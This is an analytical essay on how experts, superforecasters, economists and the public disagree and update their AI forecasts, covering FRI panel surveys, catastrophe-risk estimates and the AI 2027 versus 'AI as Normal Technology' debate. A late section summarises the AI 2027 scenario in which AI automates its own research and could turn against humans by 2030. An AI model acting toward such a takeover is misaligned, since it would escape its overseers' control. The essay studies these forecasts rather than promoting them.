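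Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. About 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving these experts' answers less weight, and the results hardly changed.

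Asking the same people twice is a better test of convergence than comparing two separate surveys. If one survey finds experts and superforecasters far apart and a later one finds them close, the two groups may have converged, or the later survey may have recruited people with milder views. With a panel, the institute can limit the comparison to people who answered both times, so an average cannot change just because some members left, as the medians could in the 2022 tournament. The people who keep answering may still be unusual. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second.

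Panelists can follow the same public news about AI and look up how the rest of the panel answered earlier surveys, but they don't debate each other as the tournament's teams did. If their forecasts converge, they may have learned the same things from the news, or some may have deferred to the others' published forecasts.

### The repeated question

The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. These are the top four levels:

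| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Panelists gave a probability for each level of impact AI might have by 2040. A panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities. Someone who puts 50% on level 7, 30% on level 8 and 20% on level 9 has an expected level of 7.7. This average treats every step on the scale as equally large, although the step from electricity to agriculture may not be the same size as the step from credit cards to electricity.

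The panel answered in summer 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the mean expected levels of those who answered both times, who included 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
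| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and the gap between the superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

The experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts rather than moving toward each other, and the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. Movement in the same direction is poor evidence that the groups persuaded each other, as it was in the 2022 tournament, where both groups' forecasts fell. It seems more likely that they responded to the same news and that it surprised the superforecasters more.

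The narrowing is also small. It would not have happened if about a dozen of the panel's 60 superforecasters had answered one level lower in 2026.

Superforecasters and experts now nearly agree on how much AI will change society, which is what the scale measures, but they agree less on whether the change will be good. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

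### Agreement within a group

Two groups can reach the same average forecast while their members still disagree widely. Suppose half of a group expects level 7 and the other half expects level 9, for an average of 8. The average stays at 8 if everyone moves to level 8, but also if the lower half moves to level 6 and the upper half to level 10, which widens the disagreement.

Individual panelists moved much more than the averages suggest. While 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, even though both groups' averages rose. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people have a settled opinion about whether AI resembles credit cards or electricity. If the institute had also repeated the question after a week, it could have estimated how much answers vary when nothing has happened.

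The institute's summary compares the groups' averages, not the spread of individual answers, but it also reports the level each person considered most likely, which is some evidence about the spread. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, so the chance that two randomly chosen experts would both choose it rose from about 14% to 28%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43%. So the experts probably converged a little among themselves, and the superforecasters' opinions mostly shifted upward. This measure is crude because someone almost evenly divided between two levels can switch after a tiny change of mind, and because it leaves out how much probability people give to extreme outcomes.

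In the same survey, panelists forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of their labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that, if this happens, it happens by 2039, rising to 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

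These dates show how unsure a typical expert is, not the range of expert opinion. The middle half of that expert's forecast covers 26 years, so two such experts could give central dates ten years apart and still find each other's dates quite plausible. The dates also leave out the 20% chance that the panel has not agreed by 2100. When that chance is included, the median expert gives AGI by 2050 a probability of about 40%. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'.

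Murphy and colleagues measured disagreement and uncertainty separately in the first three surveys. They combined all the experts' forecasts on a question into one distribution and divided its variance into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert thinks a figure is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 30%. The variance of each forecast, which is the average squared distance from its mean, is 25. The two means, 15% and 25%, also have a variance of 25. The total variance is 50, half from each expert's uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

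The variation in the panel's actual forecasts divided almost as evenly. Across all questions where experts could express uncertainty, 49% came from uncertainty within each forecaster and 51% from disagreement between them. (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* applies a similar method to economists' disagreements.) When asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, a quarter of experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more. A typical expert's own middle range was similar, at 9% to 28%. Disagreement accounted for about 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030, so it was larger relative to experts' own uncertainty for the later year.

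These experts disagree more mildly than the 2023 participants did. If a colleague's estimate lies within the range an expert considers plausible, ordinary evidence could bring their estimates together. In 2023, every skeptic gave existential catastrophe a lower probability than any concerned participant did.

A clear result can also end a disagreement at once. In 2025 a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. The odds at 81% are ten times those at 30%. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, settled the question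 in November, 14 years before the 2040 deadline. The experts can still disagree about what such results mean for the rest of society.

### A measurement that arrived during the survey

Besides testing for dangerous abilities, METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need for it, and then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the record was about 1.5 hours. The panel forecast the record at the end of the year, and also the year in which a model would reach eight hours:

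| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of December and nearly reached the other two. Most panelists had probably answered before the result was published, so their forecasts were not reactions to it.

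All three groups expected almost the same record at the end of 2026, but the dates they gave for reaching eight hours differed by up to nine years. Their similar forecasts for 2026 were therefore weak evidence that they agreed on the trend.

The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4, a factor of about 2.3, in eight months, but allowed up to four years for it to rise from 3.4 hours to eight, a factor of about 2.4. The medians may come from different people, and some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown. Others may have been thinking in hours added, although past progress had come in doublings. Todd admits to a similar mistake, saying he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

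Earlier surveys had underestimated AI in the same way. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. But the panel's forecasts were also far too low for FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026.

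Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. That would explain why the superforecasters raised their 2040 forecasts more than the experts did, but not why the public, who had been at least as wrong, barely changed theirs. Members of the public may have followed the news less closely, in which case the three groups did not really share the same evidence.

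Even the superforecasters' change was modest considering how badly the panel had misjudged the tests. A panelist could reasonably think that test scores are weak evidence of how fast companies and governments adopt AI. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026.

### Forecasts of risk

The panel's ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered dangers. Like the 2022 tournament, it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's forecasts under two scenarios. In one, AI progress until 2030 is slow and leaves AI a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and produces AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's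 *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the forecasts that assume neither scenario.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median forecast for 2100 is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. So many experts' forecasts depend heavily on the speed of progress, which they should know much more about by 2030. It's unclear whether that knowledge would bring their forecasts closer together, because the medians don't show how much the experts disagree about the likely speed or what each would conclude from learning it.

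The experts' 5% for 2100 lies between the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament, which were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. This does not show convergence, because the difference may reflect who was asked. The 12% came from 32 AI specialists, while the panel includes many economists and policy researchers.

On smaller disasters, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

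Experts and superforecasters also agreed on a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that foreign nationals lose access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a panelist who had predicted early government intervention could still reasonably feel vindicated.

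In the tenth survey, which ran from June 16 to July 7, the panel forecast AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid. Yet most groups expected average life satisfaction to hardly change in either case.

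### Why panelists disagree

Profession explains little of the disagreement among the experts. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy experts, and these were rarely statistically significant. Each profession contains people who expect AI to change a great deal and people who don't.

The institute also collects written explanations, which suggest that panelists often disagree about how society will respond. In the ninth survey, both optimists and pessimists thought faster AI progress would be more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They differed on whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Panelists also disagreed about what counts as a risk from AI. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without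 it was hard to imagine, while others considered pandemics or wars substantial dangers in their own right.

Panelists sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same event. When Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model generally, those who expected early government restrictions took this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to require them. Those who expected restrictions later argued that governments have less need to act if companies restrain themselves. Jern and colleagues analyzed this kind of disagreement, in which the meaning of a fact depends on a background belief, in this case about whether voluntary restraint leads to regulation or replaces it.

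Panelists who gave similar forecasts did not always agree on the reasons. In the fourth survey, some attributed AI companies' high valuations and the rush to build data centers to a financial bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people. Two panelists could therefore make the same forecast for 2026 but disagree later, once it became clear whether companies had earned the extra revenue. Explanations also differed in the tenth survey. Some panelists doubted that new treatments would save many lives, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths from these diseases high. Others thought AI might reduce the poverty.

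### Disputes over how the institute reported the results

In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two questions have different answers.

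Suppose a panelist puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is, and 20% to call it rapid if it isn't. On average, she should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to call it rapid. If the institute reported that answer as her probability of rapid progress, it would overstate her probability by more than half. Panelists could also have misread the question, which came with more than three pages of scenarios. One superforecaster said that he had misread it.

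The institute corrected the wording. Ezra Karger defended asking people to predict the panel's verdict, because the institute can later score such a prediction, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but thought the institute should also have asked directly for people's own probabilities. That seems right, especially for measuring disagreement, because two people with opposite views of AI could give the same answer if they also had different opinions of the panel. The 2026 AGI question is clearer, since it asks for the probability that most panelists will agree, but answering it still partly involves forecasting other people's opinions.

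Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included ambitious achievements, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If panelists disagree that much about what the scenario describes, this may partly explain why their conditional forecasts of catastrophe differ.

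A later dispute concerned ForecastBench, the institute's test comparing AI systems' forecasting with that of superforecasters. In the panel's fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's blog called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) that many of them had expected AI to win early because of how the test works. The test's human score dates from 2024, many of its questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sports, and so many AI systems take it that one might beat the human score by luck.

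The company has a commercial interest in the answer. The blog mentioned that people disputed the milestone's significance, but the more detailed caveats were in the institute's full report. People who read only the blog could have missed that some superforecasters who predicted an early date thought the milestone would mean little. An AI model matched the superforecasters' score in July 2026, earlier than every group's median prediction, but those who had discounted the test in advance had little reason to change their minds.

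## Economists given the same scenarios of AI progress

People may forecast different economic effects from AI because they disagree about how capable it will become, or about what capable AI does to an economy. Test results should settle disagreements about capabilities within a few years, but they might not reduce disagreements about economic effects at all, even among people who have seen every result.

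Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and 13 co-authors tested whether people disagree more about how fast AI will progress or about how a given rate of progress would affect the economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, they asked people to forecast the American economy, and then to forecast it again assuming that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Nearly all of the economists' disagreement was about what would happen within a scenario.

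### The survey and its scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable doctoral student's | Automated laboratories that make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells | Years of research compressed into months or days |
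| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing if necessary |

An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The researchers reminded participants that regulation, social norms or slow adoption might keep such systems out of use.

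Participants gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of a panel of experts at the end of 2030. The average economist gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. The other groups' averages for rapid progress were similar, from 13% for superforecasters to 18% for the public. Individuals differed much more than the group averages did. A quarter of economists gave slow progress less than 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

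### What participants expected

The table gives median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth if progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% |
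| AI experts | 3% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median forecasts of economists and AI experts combined are 4% annual economic growth and 55% labor force participation. That growth rate would match the one during the American boom of 1951 to 1973. No group's median came near the 30% a year that some writers think such AI could produce. Economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity to hold growth back.

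The researchers attribute roughly half of the expected fall in labor force participation to AI. Economists expected participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if progress is rapid, and to 59.2% if it is slow. If AI displaces hardly anyone in the slow scenario, the 2.8-point fall there comes from other causes, mainly aging. AI would then account for the other 4.2 of the 7 points in the rapid scenario, which is 60% of the fall, or about 11 million people. The researchers round this down to half and 10 million because the calculation is imprecise. The 55% is a median weighted to correct for the economists who took part being younger and more often European than those invited. The unweighted median was 58%.

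Economists and the public differed only modestly in their overall forecasts of growth and participation, but they favored different policies. Among the public, 57% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

### Disagreement about progress and disagreement about effects

Suppose three economists forecast growth, and the only question about AI is whether progress will be rapid:

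| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 60% | 6% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Felix | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Greta | 10% | 8% | 4% | 4.4% |

Erin and Greta have the same overall forecast, two points above Felix's. Once they all know whether progress was rapid, Erin and Felix will agree exactly, while Greta and Felix will still be two points apart.

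The researchers measured both kinds of disagreement with variance, as Murphy and colleagues did for the monthly panel. With two scenarios, their formulas come to this:

disagreement about effects = variance of the forecasters' expected outcomes within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios

disagreement about progress = variance of the forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress × (difference between the two scenarios' average outcomes)²

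In either scenario, Greta's and Felix's growth forecasts are each one point from their mean, so their disagreement about effects is 1. They give rapid progress the same probability, so their disagreement about progress is 0. Erin and Felix agree about effects, so their disagreement there is 0. Their probabilities of rapid progress are each 0.25 from their mean, which gives a variance of 0.0625. Since the scenarios differ by four points of growth, their disagreement about progress is 0.0625 × 4² = 1.

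The rest of the total variance is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and what would follow. To estimate it, the researchers asked for a low, middle and high forecast, fitted a curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves. These are the resulting shares of the total variance:

| Forecast | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about progress |
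|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth in 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth in 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Economists, participation in 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Economists, participation in 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, growth in 2050 | 68.4% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| AI experts, participation in 2050 | 37.6% | 61.7% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters, participation in 2050 | 74.3% | 25.4% | 0.2% |

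About 98% of economists' disagreement over growth in 2030 is therefore about AI's effects. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quoted a summary that attributed 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. But almost all of that 5.2% is each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, not disagreement between forecasters.

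Economists who thought rapid AI progress relatively likely did not expect it to have a larger effect on growth than other economists did. Their median overall growth forecast for 2030 was 2.6%, against 2.2% for the others. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the medians were 3.3% and 3.5% respectively.

Economists who expected faster economic growth from rapid AI progress also tended to expect lower labor force participation. Among those who thought rapid progress would bring growth of at least 5% by 2030, the median forecast of participation in 2050 after such progress was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the rest. This suggests that the economists disagree about something general, such as how far AI will replace workers.

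### Why another comparison found the opposite

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected published forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. Both findings could be right, because they concern different people. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of 18% a year. The two accept much of the same economic theory but apply it to very different kinds of AI.

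Few people in the survey held views as extreme as Korinek's scenarios, which affects the result. Measured disagreement about progress is proportional to the square of the difference in growth between the scenarios, and economists on average expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. If they had expected ten points, the same differences in their probabilities would have counted a hundred times as much. The researchers also capped growth at 10% in the pooled curves so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate.

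They also combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario for this calculation, because participants had given low and high forecasts only overall and for rapid progress. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about effects. The resulting error is probably small, because economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. By a rough calculation, correcting it would move 1% to 2% of the total variance from effects to progress, and disagreement about effects would still be several times larger than disagreement about progress.

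### What test results would leave unresolved

If most of the disagreement is about AI's effects, then benchmark scores and other evidence about the pace of AI won't resolve most of it. Evidence of rapid progress might even increase it. The middle half of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 runs from 2% to 3% overall, and from 2.9% to 4.5% assuming rapid progress. For AI experts' 2050 forecasts, the range widens much more. The middle half runs from 2.1% to 5.5% overall, and from 3.1% to 10% assuming rapid progress.

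The monthly panel provides a rough check, because it answered a shorter version of the survey in February and March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Yet both groups' median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5%, and both expected 55% participation in 2050 if progress is rapid. The panel's economists expected slightly more growth by 2050, 3% rather than 2.5%. The two groups are different people, and most of the main survey took place earlier, so the comparison cannot show how a group's forecasts would change if it changed its mind about progress. But the similar forecasts are what one would expect if beliefs about progress have little influence on economic forecasts.

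The panel also included computer scientists, who expected larger effects on work. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 after rapid progress was 50%, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less.

### Whether everyone imagined the same scenario

The inference fails if people asked to assume the same scenario imagined different things. The researchers acknowledge that each scenario combines mental and physical abilities, so one person might picture brilliant software and clumsy robots while another pictures both advancing together. Two people could also agree that progress will be rapid while one expects it to barely fit the description and the other expects it to go far beyond. In both cases, the calculation would count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. The researchers think this had little effect, because most participants who departed from the scenarios assumed faster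 progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

That reply is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part, objects in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the scenarios don't cover AI after 2030. The blogger gave rapid progress a 49% chance and, in the panel's version of the survey, forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. In the blogger's view, moderate progress would only delay the replacement of most human labor by a couple of years, so learning which scenario had happened would barely change this forecast. Other participants may have assumed that AI would stop improving soon after 2030. They would then disagree with the blogger about AI's capabilities, but the calculation counts this as disagreement about its effects.

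This objection seems right, so the 2050 figures cannot separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about economics. It applies less to the 2030 figures, which have a smaller problem because they cover growth from 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe the end of 2030. Two people who both assume rapid progress may disagree about how much of it comes early enough to affect growth in those years.

Bayesian Investor also doubts that capabilities can be separated from the speed of adoption. Companies usually take years to reorganize around a new technology, but AI able to found and run companies would not have to wait for them. Economists who rely on the history of electricity may not have considered this. The researchers suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. The AI experts may also be unusually cautious for their field,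 since only 30 of the roughly 2,200 people on the researchers' list of people in the AI industry completed the survey.

### Waiting for the economy to decide

Growth and employment are measurable, so disagreement about AI's effects on them could eventually be resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to score the forecasts as results arrive. But growth depends on so much besides AI that a single result may be weak evidence about whose view was right. For example, one economist might expect growth of 2.9% by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, while another expects 4.5%. Economists' typical range for this forecast, from 1.2% to 5.5%, implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If both economists were that uncertain, progress was rapid and growth came out at exactly 4.5%, the likelihood ratio in favor of the second economist's view would be only about 1.6.

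In their forecasts for 2050, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% after rapid progress, and another quarter expected 3.1% or less. Data on actual growth would make this disagreement easier to resolve. Given the experts' typical uncertainty, actual growth of 10% would favor the 10% forecast over the 3.1% forecast by a factor of about 24. That particular figure won't be available until the late 2040s, although growth on that scale should start to show earlier.

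More detailed data could help sooner, but people may disagree about what caused the changes they show. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes an American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether employers had adopted generative AI. Economists who expect large effects can take the American figures as an early sign of them, while those who expect small effects can use the Danish figures to argue that something else is responsible.

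## Two schools of AI forecasters reading the same results

The economists disagreed mostly about what capable AI does to the economy. A similar disagreement divides two groups of writers who have argued in public since April 2025. One group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The other wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity and the internet did. The two groups published a joint article in November 2025 about what they agreed on. A year later, after striking new results in AI, they were probably further apart.

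### How progress turns into effects

*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, depends on a feedback loop. AI becomes good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further, until companies no longer need human researchers. The result is superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental work, which then overcomes the obstacles that slow down ordinary technologies. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the scenario automates most of the economy by about 2029 and could turn against humans as early as 2030. Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought the future would probably move more slowly, and presented the scenario as roughly an 80th percentile case for speed.

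The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main obstacles are outside the laboratory. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts even electricity as a "normal" technology, so the word does not mean unimportant. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organizations slowly rearrange their work around them. A better model speeds up only part of this process. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI can't learn in a laboratory to do everything people do. It would have to learn some of it from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve.

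Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment.

Each group has given some idea of what would count against its view. Kokotajlo and his co-authors filled their scenario with figures that people could check year by year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view is wrong if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can, as well but faster and more cheaply. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself by automating AI research. Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a general-purpose personal assistant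 worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

Disappointing AI models, however, are not evidence for the thesis of *AI as Normal Technology*. A guide in the newsletter of the same name warned readers that if they had moved toward the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a letdown, they might not have understood it. By the same logic, an impressive model is not strong evidence against the thesis if organizations take decades to make full use of that model. *AI 2027* is therefore easier to test, because a year of disappointing progress counts against it almost at once, while a year of impressive progress is much weaker evidence against *AI as Normal Technology*.

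### What they agreed on in 2025

In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They tried to find questions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also there, then brought the two groups together to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

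Both groups thought AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, which they thought would probably not happen before 2029, although the *AI 2027* group agreed to that date "only barely". They thought a single AI system might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require companies to be open about safety and let independent auditors examine their models.

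They still disagreed about what high test scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, and they think a system can excel at a programming test without being able to replace programmers. *AI 2027* accepts that a gap exists between tests and real work but considers it smaller, and treats some tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. *AI 2027* expects that automation to lead to an explosion of new abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data, or some other bottleneck, to prevent one.

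Asterisk reports changed forecasts only from the *AI 2027* authors. Since April, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. These later dates brought them closer to the other group, but the three attributed the change to recent events and improvements in their forecasting model, not to Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments.

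The failed search for near-term disagreements resembles what Karger found in the 2022 tournament, where the most and least worried participants made much the same short-run forecasts. In their joint article, the two schools said they were working on measurements that would show early which of their predicted futures was happening.

### Later and then earlier

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they had forecast were growing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%. If the pace had stayed at 65%, the AI 2027 scenario's rise from automated programming to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than through 2027.

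People disagreed even about what this scorecard meant. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that by the authors' own estimate, AI's "uplift", the amount by which it speeds up work, was only 17% of what they had predicted. The 65% came mostly from test scores, data centers and other indirect measures of what AI can do in practice. A member of the *AI 2027* team answered that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction.

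The team then moved its forecasts earlier, in several steps. It used different milestones at different times:

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
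| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | The whole team thinks 2027 likely |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an automated coder as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher arrives when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. This second milestone is close to strong AGI, so the team's dates for it moved forward by years.

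The same measurements support many forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they had been extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. But people disagree about how sharply that trend should curve upward, and small differences in the assumed curve lead to vastly different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and if that gain doubles every six months, engineers will be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. This method also requires assuming that the doubling time stays the same.

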